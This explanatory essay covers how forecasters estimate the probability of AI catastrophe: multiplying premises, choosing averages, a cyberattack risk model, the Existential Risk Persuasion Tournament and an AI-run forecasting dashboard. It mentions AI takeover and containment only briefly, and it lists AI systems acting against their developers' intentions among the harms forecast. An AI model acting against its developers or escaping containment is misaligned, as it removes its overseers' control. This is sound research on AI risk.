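Vague premises can push the product up as well as down. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to "strong incentives", counting any reasonable commercial interest, then gives 65% to the next premise while imagining a desperate race between companies. The product is 52%. But if the 80% consists of a 40% chance of a desperate race and a 40% chance of milder interest, and the next premise has a 30% chance under milder interest, the correct figure is 38% (0.4 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.30). The 52% is too high because the forecaster used a loose meaning of "strong incentives" for the first premise and a strict one for the next.

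Carlsmith's third premise is especially open to this, since "much harder" and "superficially attractive" have no agreed thresholds. He conceded that his premises were too imprecise for a prediction market, but warned that very precise definitions can exclude scenarios that ought to count. Putting the whole argument into one question instead can hide how many separate things have to happen. Writing out the steps at least lets people see where they disagree, as the superforecasters' answers to the last three premises show.

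### Which average to use

In 2022 the health economist Alex Bates argued that the AI risk community had overestimated the danger because it ignored uncertainty about each step. He replaced the single probability for each step with a distribution and reported a risk of 1.6%.

Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps. The chance of each is either 1% or 50%, depending on facts we don't know, and we consider both values equally likely. Each step then has an average chance of 25.5%, but the chance of both depends on how their uncertainties are related.

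| First step | Second step | Chance of catastrophe | Weight if independent | Weight if they move together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 25% | 50% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 25% | 0% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.5% | 25% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| **Expected chance** | | | **6.5%** | **12.5%** |

If the two unknown facts are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 6.5%. If a single fact, such as whether AI systems are easy to control, determines the chance of both steps, it is 12.5%. The average chance of each step is the same in both cases. With six steps, dependence can change the result much more. One of Bates's readers imagined two people, one giving 10% to every step and the other 99%. Averaging their final probabilities gives 47%, while averaging their answers at each step and multiplying the averages as if the steps were independent gives 2.6%.

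The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. For 1% and 50% it is 7.1%, and using this figure for both steps gives a risk of 0.5%. If the steps are independent, 0.5% is the median risk across the four cases. It describes a typical case but understates the probability of catastrophe, because it gives too little weight to the case where both steps are at 50%. Suppose someone sold tickets on 1,000 separate chains of this kind for half a cent each, with each ticket paying $1 if its chain ended in catastrophe. They would collect $5 and expect to pay out $65. Half a cent would be a fair price only if one step were always at 1% when the other was at 50%.

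### Bates's 1.6%

Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. They gave probabilities for six steps adapted from Carlsmith's, without the 2070 deadline and on the assumption that AGI is invented. He then simulated 5,000 chains, drawing an answer to each step at random, so one chain could combine answers from six people. He took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilizations.

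About half of the simulated chains had a risk below 3%. Bates was right that one very low answer is enough to make a whole chain unlikely, and that many people overlook this. The other answers can't compensate, because no probability can exceed 100%. But his 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds across all the chains (odds are p ÷ (1 − p), which is almost the same as p when p is small). The ordinary mean was 9.65%.

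The ordinary mean gives the probability of catastrophe. Around 5% of the chains had a risk of at least 50%. If the chains represent possible worlds, as Bates intended, those alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points, which is already more than 1.6%. The mean can also be found without the simulation, because the expected product of independent steps equals the product of their expected values. Multiplying the ordinary means of the survey answers gives 9.74%, which differs slightly from the simulated mean because of random sampling and missing answers. Uncertainty about independent steps therefore spreads out the possible levels of risk without lowering their mean.

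The assumption of independence also lowered the result. When readers asked what happened if each respondent's answers stayed together, Bates calculated both averages again.

| | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers drawn independently | 9.65% | 1.6% |

Mixing the answers nearly halves the ordinary mean, while switching to the geometric mean divides it by six, so the choice of average accounts for most of the low headline estimate. Some of the dependence between a person's answers may reflect habit, since a cautious respondent may choose low numbers for everything. But people who expect AI to be easy to control have good reason to be optimistic about several steps, so treating the answers as fully independent is hard to defend.

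The geometric mean is also very sensitive to low answers. Removing the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each step, as a reader suggested, raised it from 1.6% to about 7%. Forecasters have reasons to use the geometric mean of odds when pooling different people's complete forecasts, but most of Bates's chains were forecasts that nobody had made. He accepted that either average could plausibly be defended and said his main point was the distribution.

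That point is still useful because a government might prepare differently for an even chance of a 1% or a 33% risk than for a known 17% risk, especially if research could reveal which of the two it faces. Bates found that the best clue to this was whether people could contain an AI that tried to take over. But his survey asked only for single probabilities. A respondent who says 50% may be sure that the chance is even, or may think the problem is either very easy or very hard without knowing which. The spread of 42 people's answers can't distinguish between these views, so it is a poor guide to how many low-risk worlds there are.

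### From takeover to cyberattacks

SaferAI, a nonprofit based in Paris, applies the same multiplication to narrower harms. Its paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines risk as how often a harmful sequence of events begins, times the chance that it runs to completion, times the harm it causes. The paper splits the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes in a year. For example, if 100 criminal groups each tried ten attacks a year, with a 2% success rate and $1 million of damage per success, the expected damage would be $20 million a year. If AI raised all four factors by 50%, the total would be about $101 million, because 1.5^4 is about 5.06.

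A forecast of expected yearly damage is easier to check than a single probability of takeover by 2070. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage but recorded losses barely change, its makers know something is wrong.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine such models, covering attackers from amateurs to states. They divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods, and used past cases and intelligence reports to estimate the risk with little or no AI. They then asked how each factor would change if AI reached given scores on two tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench.

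Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates with confidence intervals for one of the nine models, discussed their disagreements, and then gave estimates again. For the other eight, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimates into a distribution of yearly damage.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time increased the expected damage. The expected damage would rise significantly further if AI could reliably complete every task in the two tests. No single factor explained the increase across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. Murray and colleagues advised against using the exact numbers for decisions.

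Their comparison of people and language models supports that caution. Both gave similar probabilities of success, but the language models often predicted much smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attackers. The models also expressed less uncertainty, especially about more capable AI. The human experts disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, so even if the models had matched them on quantities, that would not have proved much.

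In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts to list what such models still lack. Murray and others from SaferAI co-wrote it. One problem is the dependence between inputs, which Bates left out. Five uncertain inputs form 10 pairs that might be related, and ten form 45. Most current models assume, with little justification, that the inputs are independent. But an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Ignoring such a link makes the estimate of expected damage too low, as in the two-step example.

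A Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which, can include these links, but it requires more estimates. An event that depends on three yes-or-no conditions needs 8 probabilities, one for each combination, and ten conditions need 1,024. Standard networks also can't represent feedback loops, such as attackers changing tactics after defenders respond. The workshop's participants doubted that the extra detail would make a model more accurate where data are scarce.

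Any set of scenarios is also incomplete, so the total may be only a lower bound. Jackson and colleagues consider a lower bound useful for deciding which defenses to build first but poorly suited to showing that a system is safe. They recommend comparing several models with different assumptions. The same defense might prevent the most damage in two models even if their estimates of the total damage differ.

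Overall estimates are hardest to check for catastrophes that have never happened. Using language models to make the estimates raises a further concern, because the models are built in the same way as the systems being assessed. For now, researchers can test the estimates for individual steps. Experiments already measure how much AI helps novice hackers complete a set challenge, and the results can show whether a model's estimate for that step was too high or too low.

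## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: how the question changes the number

Carlsmith calculated his probability of an AI catastrophe by multiplying larger probabilities, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to estimate small probabilities directly. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 people estimated the chance that AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats would kill much or all of humanity. The institute also surveyed the public and found that asking the question differently could make the answer more than half a million times smaller.

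### Four stages of argument

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explained the design in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The organizers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. They defined a catastrophe, for example, as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population within five years.

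The forecasting then had four stages:

1. Each person forecast alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and they revised their answers.
3. The organizers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts could argue with each other.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and made a last revision.

Participants also had to explain their numbers at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the institute paid cash prizes to the winners.

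The participants were not a random sample of either group. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger remembers three superforecasters who declined to join because they thought the risks were negligible. A reader of the results pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Experts willing to debate existential risk with strangers for four months may be unusually open to the idea that a catastrophe could happen. On the other hand, Karger suggests that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to prevent disasters to take part.

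### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

No one can score a forecast about 2100 until 2100, and a forecaster who correctly predicts human extinction won't be alive to receive a reward. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed a substitute called reciprocal scoring. An organizer randomly assigns forecasters with good records to separate teams, and each team predicts another team's median forecast. The teams can learn their scores within days.

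Suppose you study the evidence and conclude that the chance of extinction is 3%. The people on the other team are about as skilled as you and have the same evidence, but you can't talk to them, so your best guess at their median is also 3%. This gives you a reason to study the question carefully and report what you really think.

This reasoning fails if you know your views are unusual. If you believe 3% but expect the other team to say 0.4%, you score better by writing 0.4%. It also fails if everyone settles on an easy answer, since a forecaster who expects all the others to write 1% should write 1% too. Karger and his co-authors want ground rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical. They call the resulting scores a "silver standard" and would trust them only if they reduce noise or bias, or help predict outcomes that researchers can check.

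The tournament paid bonuses to people who both predicted other participants' forecasts accurately and wrote persuasive explanations. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the best predictors of others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is weak evidence that the lower numbers are right. These participants may have understood the arguments better, but people with typical views can also predict the typical answer by reporting their own.

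Reciprocal scoring also can't detect a mistake that both teams share. If the wording of a question makes everyone's answer a hundred times too high, the forecasters who make the same mistake as the rest get the best scores.

### The answers and how little they moved

The table gives the final medians. For particular threats, the experts are those who specialize in that threat.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
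|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from asteroids and other non-human causes | About 0.004% | 0.004% |

The experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for AI and nuclear war, but not for asteroids and similar natural threats, whose odds can be estimated partly from the geological and astronomical record. Participants who gave a high probability for one human-made threat also tended to give high probabilities for the others, which suggests that general beliefs about how fragile the world is affected their answers.

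Four months of argument changed the forecasts little. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% in the first stage to 0.38% at the end, and the AI experts' fell from 6% to 3%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger puts little weight on this change because news about AI during those months could have caused it.

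Some of the exchanges were poor. Karger describes an expert who based a forecast on numbers in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster who replied that this was one random philosopher's opinion. Participants complained afterward that their teammates were mostly anonymous usernames and that replies could take more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. One participant spent 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics. Video calls and smaller teams might have worked better.

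Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest another reason. When the outcome is decades away, people risk little embarrassment and can look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried the others were. The first finding is hard to interpret, since someone who expects danger only from much more capable AI would also make ordinary forecasts for the next two years. Better discussion may not be enough to produce agreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people chosen for their disagreement, and the two sides' estimates of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 were 20% and 0.12%.

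The two groups' median probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100 differ by a factor of eight, but the answers within each group differ far more. Among superforecasters who gave a probability above zero, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest. Half of the superforecasters' answers were between zero and 0.38%. These look nearly the same on an ordinary percentage scale, but some differ by factors of millions. Most of the AI experts' answers were between one in a thousand and near certainty, and two were far lower.

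### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The institute asked 912 college graduates, recruited online, about some of the same risks. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. At first, Karger wondered whether the institute had learned anything from the tournament that it couldn't have learned from random people on the internet.

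The institute then returned to the same sample with a different question. It showed people ten events with known probabilities, including getting tails in a coin toss (1 in 2), dying from lightning in a lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk. The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

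The first answer started at 5%, or 1 in 20, and fell by a factor of 750,000. The second started at 1 in 50 and fell by a factor of 600,000. Nothing about AI or the other threats had changed enough to explain this, so at least one of the two sets of answers, and perhaps both, was a very poor guide to what people believed.

Two things had changed between the surveys, the format of the answer and the list of examples. The medians for extinction from any cause show what is missing:

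| | No examples | Ten examples, some very rare |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | 5% | Not asked |
| Answer as "1 in X" | Not asked | 1 in 15 million |

The format might account for a factor of 10 and the examples for a factor of 75,000, or the other way round. Their effects might also depend on each other. The format could matter because people mostly see percentages in weather reports and elections, where 1% or 2% already seems tiny, but see "1 in X" in connection with lotteries. Respondents may have learned from the examples how far apart small probabilities can be, or they may have anchored on them, giving answers closer to those numbers whether or not they were relevant.

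Readers of the results proposed two experiments that would help separate these effects. One keeps the examples of rare events but writes them as percentages, so that death by lightning becomes 0.0003%. The other keeps the "1 in X" format but uses familiar examples, such as 1 in 6 for rolling a five and 1 in 100 for eventually dying in a car accident. If answers stayed near 1 in 15 million in the first experiment and rose to a few percent in the second, the examples of rare events would be the main cause.

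The institute also tried a list without the rarest examples, and found that several people chose the lowest probability on whichever list they saw. These respondents seem to have been ranking extinction as less likely than anything else mentioned, so the number they gave depended on the list. A percentage can have the same problem. Karger recalls a podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at perhaps 15%.

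Nobody had repeated the experiment on superforecasters or experts when Karger gave his interview in 2024. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect in these groups, because most of the experts had already thought about these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The tournament gives this some support, because its participants gave very small numbers even when answering in percentages. They gave 0.004% for asteroids and similar threats, and the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million.

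Even a smaller effect could still be large. If the change lowered the superforecasters' answers by a factor of 1,000 instead of 600,000, their 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000. Before answering, participants had seen any estimates available from earlier experts, and those could have served as anchors too.

### Practice on lightning and bee stings

Researchers can test ways of asking about small probabilities by using risks with known answers. Karger demonstrated this on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, by asking her for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000, so one example reduced her error from a factor of at least 20 to a factor of about 1.4.

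One successful guess doesn't show that examples usually help. Lightning is a good comparison for bee stings because both are rare accidents, and Rodriguez could reason that allergies to stings are more common than lightning strikes. It is much harder to say whether extinction from AI is more likely than a newborn becoming president.

Before the tournament began, Karger and his co-authors recommended in their 2022 proposal that forecasters train in simulated worlds to learn to judge probabilities below 1%. After the tournament, the institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* listed better ways of eliciting low probabilities among its five research topics. By the time of the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, a team led by Pavel Atanasov had collected forecasts from a few hundred people. Some methods of asking seemed to produce more accurate answers than others,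 but Karger didn't know whether the result would hold in a larger sample. In 2025 the institute still described methods for low-probability forecasts as future work.

A method that produces accurate probability estimates for lightning may not do so for extinction. It could stop people from writing 2% when they mean "almost impossible", but it can't help them determine whether extinction from AI is almost impossible.

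### Pooling answers that differ by factors of thousands

When individual answers are so far apart, the choice of average can matter as much as the choice of forecasters. Suppose five forecasters give 0.0001%, 0.01%, 0.4%, 3% and 30%. Their mean is 6.7%, their median is 0.4%, and their geometric mean of odds, the method used for Bates's 1.6%, is 0.14%. The mean is almost 50 times the geometric mean of odds.

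The table shows how each one responds when a single answer changes.

| | All five answers | 30% becomes 60% | 0.0001% becomes zero | 0.0001% left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.7% | 12.7% | 6.7% | 8.4% |
| Median | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.14% | 0.18% | 0 | 0.85% |

The mean is an equally weighted mixture, so it suits forecasters with competing theories, just as a mixture suited Cotra's competing hypotheses. Its weakness is that one person who exaggerates can determine the result. Here the 30% forecast supplies 6 of the mean's 6.7 percentage points, while the two lowest forecasters could raise their answers tenfold and barely change the mean.

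The median limits the effect of exaggerated answers in either direction, and the tournament used it for its headline figures. But it doesn't reflect how far the other answers are from the middle. Even if two of the five forecasters had good evidence for 3% and 30%, the median would be the same as if they had both said 0.5%.

The geometric mean of odds gives a tenfold disagreement in odds the same weight anywhere on the scale. That makes sense if the forecasters all have roughly the same belief, such as "very unlikely", and differ mainly in how they turn it into a number. It also responds consistently to shared evidence. If the five forecasters learn something that triples everyone's odds, the geometric mean of odds triples too, while the arithmetic mean of their probabilities rises from 6.7% to 13.2%, which only about doubles its odds.

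Forecasting tournaments provide some evidence for pooling of this kind. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*, include a weighted average of log-odds among the methods that extract wisdom from crowds. With equal weights, this is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of odds. But researchers have mostly studied ordinary questions about politics and economics. The data in *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014), for example, came from 2,365 forecasters and 166 events between 2011 and 2013, including whether all 17 eurozone countries would ratify a larger bailout fund by November 2011. Karger says that most evidence on how to forecast comes from questions with true probabilities between 20% and 80%. A method that works in that range may fail when the probability is one in a million.

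A single forecast of zero also makes the geometric mean of odds zero, whatever the other forecasts are. In the tournament, 7 of the 163 answers on extinction from AI by 2100 were exactly zero, and 6 of those came from superforecasters. Some of the seven forecasters may have meant that extinction was impossible, and others may have rounded down a very small probability.

An analyst can replace each zero with a small number, but has to choose which one. In the five-person example, replacing the lowest answer with one in a billion gives a pooled probability of 0.035%, and replacing it with one in a quadrillion gives 0.002%. Leaving out the zeros is no better, because it removes the most skeptical people and raises the result. The analyst would do better to ask participants who answer zero what evidence would change their minds. No evidence can raise a true zero, so most would probably choose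 a positive number after thinking about it.

The same differences appear in the tournament's real data. When each answer on extinction from AI is converted to a yearly risk and zeros are left out, the mean across all participants is about 22 times the geometric mean. Anyone who quotes a single pooled figure should therefore say how it was pooled. For most decisions about catastrophe, the mean seems the better starting point, because the participants had different theories of the danger. But the mean is less trustworthy when the question's format may have produced the high answers.

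### What 38 resolved questions revealed

The tournament also included shorter-range questions so that researchers could later check who had been accurate. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the outcomes that occurred.

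| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Someone who trusted the two groups equally on AI progress should now lean toward the experts. By Bayes' rule, the Olympiad result alone raises trust in the experts from 50% to 79% (8.6 ÷ 10.9). Treating all four results as independent would raise it to 98%, which is too high because the errors probably share a cause.

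The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so their better AI forecasts may partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

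Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's report on the results, also found that both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors such rules. For example, a rule that always predicts no catastrophe will score well until one happens. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no evidence that the median beat extending the trend.

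The institute had hoped to learn whether the most accurate forecasters were more or less worried about extinction. But the correlations between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-range risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Karger had expected an unclear result. He and his colleagues found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had very similar median forecasts for the next few years. If both groups gave an Olympiad gold the same low probability, the gold should surprise them equally, and we can't use it to tell which group is right about extinction.

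### Whose number to use

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about elections, prices and protests that had answers within a year or two. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) stress this limit in a reply to critics led by Nassim Taleb, a writer on extreme risks. They explain that the research aimed to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgments, which required questions with quick answers, and never aimed to estimate the tails of distributions. The superforecasters' record is therefore only a weak reason to prefer 0.38% to 3%, though it is a reason to trust them on ordinary questions.

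The experts know more about the technology, but nobody has checked their calibration on events this rare either. Many of them also chose their careers because they were worried about its risks. The true probability could easily be outside the range between the two medians.

Some of the tournament's questions for 2030 may better show which group forecasts more accurately. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by then, and experts gave 9%. If he does, that will be further evidence that the experts were better at forecasting the speed of AI progress. Either outcome will be only weak evidence about whether AGI leads to extinction.

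For now, Karger recommends trying both groups' numbers and seeing whether the decision changes. Suppose a $10 billion safety program would cut the chance of extinction from AI by one-hundredth of its present value, and a government is willing to pay up to $10 million to save a life. With 8 billion people at risk, the program would save about 304,000 lives on average, at $33,000 each, if the superforecasters' 0.38% is right, and 2.4 million lives, at about $4,200 each, if the experts' 3% is right. Both figures are well below $10 million per life, so the government should fund the program whichever group is right.

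At the public's estimate of 1 in 30 million, the program is expected to save fewer than three lives, at $3.75 billion each, and looks like a waste of money. It looks like a bargain at 2%, the same people's earlier answer. In this example, changing how the question is asked reverses the decision, but the eightfold disagreement that remained after four months of debate doesn't affect it.

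## Automated forecasts of AI catastrophe: the AIRO dashboard

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament took 169 people four months. In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which AI models estimate the chance of catastrophe every week. The models can answer many questions without fatigue and can use news from the previous week. The best AI systems forecast ordinary events about as well as superforecasters, but this accuracy is weak evidence that they can distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from a risk of 1 in 10,000.

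### How the models make their forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, taking no more than one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale. The headline figure is the median of the four answers. Since the four models come from two companies and can read the same web pages, they probably share some errors.

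The main question is how likely a global catastrophe is. The institute defines this as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The models give probabilities for periods ranging from the next six months to the rest of the century. They give separate probabilities for catastrophes in which AI is the immediate cause and for AI-enabled loss of human power.

Other questions cover the total harm from AI-related incidents, such as epidemics started by people, cyberattacks, and AI systems acting against their developers' intentions. This harm can be deaths, illness or economic damage. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion, which values a death at $2.2 million. A cyberattack that killed nobody could pass it through economic damage alone.

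### The models and the expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the models' medians for September 10, 2026. The institute had asked experts on its monthly panel similar questions in May and June.

| | AI catastrophe: models | AI catastrophe: experts | Any catastrophe: models | Any catastrophe: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
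| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The disagreement about 2050 is almost entirely about AI. Subtracting AI catastrophes from the total leaves 2.5% for the models and 2.2% for the experts. (This is only approximate, because medians don't subtract exactly.)

The forecast risk of AI catastrophe also changes over time. The models' figures imply an average of about 0.29% a year from 2031 to 2050, nearly 30 times the risk for the next 12 months, and then 0.14% a year until 2100. Multiplying the 12-month figure by the number of years until 2050 would give about 0.24% instead of 6%.

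For 2050, the four models' answers ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median, which is the average of the middle two answers, was 6%, so both of those answers were between 4.5% and 7.5%. Opus 5's answer was therefore closer to the experts' than to any other model's. If a new model that also answered 1.5% replaced one of the other three, the median would fall to between 3% and 4.5%, so a sudden move on the dashboard could come from a new model as well as from news.

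The institute contrasts the experts' figures with a 25% estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which it describes as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. It links to a September 2025 Axios article about Amodei's "p(doom)", slang for a person's probability that AI ends in disaster. Reports usually quote him as giving a 25% chance, with no deadline, that things go "really, really badly". That could include a permanent dictatorship or a loss of human control in which few people die. Part of the gap between his 25% and the experts' 2% may therefore exist because they were answering different questions.

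### Parity with superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute takes the models' forecasts seriously mainly because of their performance on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting skill. Shortly before the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* came out in October 2025, Nate Silver predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take 1 to 2. In July 2026, the institute announced that AI had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. An AI system called Cassi ranked above them on questions taken from prediction markets, though the difference could easily have been due to chance.

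*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports two objections from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services. The first was that the human scores came from 39 superforecasters who had answered once, in July 2024, while AI developers had had two more years to improve their systems. The second was that one model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. (A price of 36 cents for a ticket that pays $1 suggests a probability of 36%.) ForecastBench gives forecasters a recent price for each market question, so a model could score well by repeating it.

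The superforecasters had seen prices too, so Dominus compared all 527 entries with the price. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was demonstrably more accurate after allowing for the number of tests, though the superforecasters and Cassi came closest. On the benchmark's index, answering 50% every time scores 50. Repeating the price scored 70.9, the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6. The institute's own baseline models typically scored 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5 when they didn't.

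Those baseline models lack the tools that AIRO's models use, so the drop to 51.5 probably overstates how much AIRO's models depend on a market price. But AIRO's models have no well-informed market price to start from for their 2050 forecasts. They may also find other people's published forecasts during their research. If they rely on those forecasts, agreement with them would not be independent confirmation.

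Some AI systems add information that the market price doesn't already contain. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), from Bridgewater's AIA Labs, describes a system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but did worse than the market on a harder set of questions. Even so, combining its forecasts with the market's was more accurate than using the market's alone.

A Metaculus contest avoids the problem of old human scores because people and AI systems compete in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual bot in summer 2026.

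In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that AI could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026 he thought it was close, and a bot was leading that summer's Metaculus Cup (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). He works with an AI forecasting company, but the contest results support him. Cowen's forecast was much better than Silver's.

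### Conditional questions and AI progress

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI equals or beats top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but notes that the best results usually come from specialized systems. General models such as ChatGPT and Claude, the kind AIRO uses, are about six months behind. He also lists types of questions for which nobody has shown that AI has the same skill, and AIRO depends on several of them.

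AIRO includes conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an event if something else happens. Each model predicts the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months ahead, then estimates the risks if the actual score is higher or lower than expected. In September, the median predicted score for March 10, 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, its probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise a probability of 0.47% to about 0.67%.

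We can check whether such answers are consistent without waiting for 2030, because the overall probability must be a weighted average of the conditional ones. If the 75th percentile is typical of the faster half of outcomes, the slower half must have a probability of about 0.27% for the average to stay at 0.47%. Consistent answers could still be wrong. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the models were still worse than top superforecasters.

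Policymakers usually want to know what causes the risk, and a conditional forecast doesn't answer that. Suppose there is an even chance of a reckless race between AI companies. With a race, fast progress is 80% likely and the risk of catastrophe is 0.85%. Without one, fast progress is 20% likely and the risk is 0.15%. Assume also that the speed of progress has no effect of its own. If we then learn that progress is fast, the probability of a race rises to 80%, and the risk is

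0.8 × 0.85% + 0.2 × 0.15% = 0.71%.

This is 1.42 times the overall risk of 0.5%, the same factor that AIRO's models gave. In this example, a law that slowed progress without ending the race would not reduce the risk.

A forecaster can get closer to a causal answer by holding other conditions fixed, such as whether an AI race is under way. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person to forecast but manageable for an AI model. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilization, to find out whether the models' answers are accurate. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which nobody can do with AI policy. The value of the preliminary policy forecasts in AIRO's launch paper depends on how well AI models can predict the effects of policies, which is still untested.

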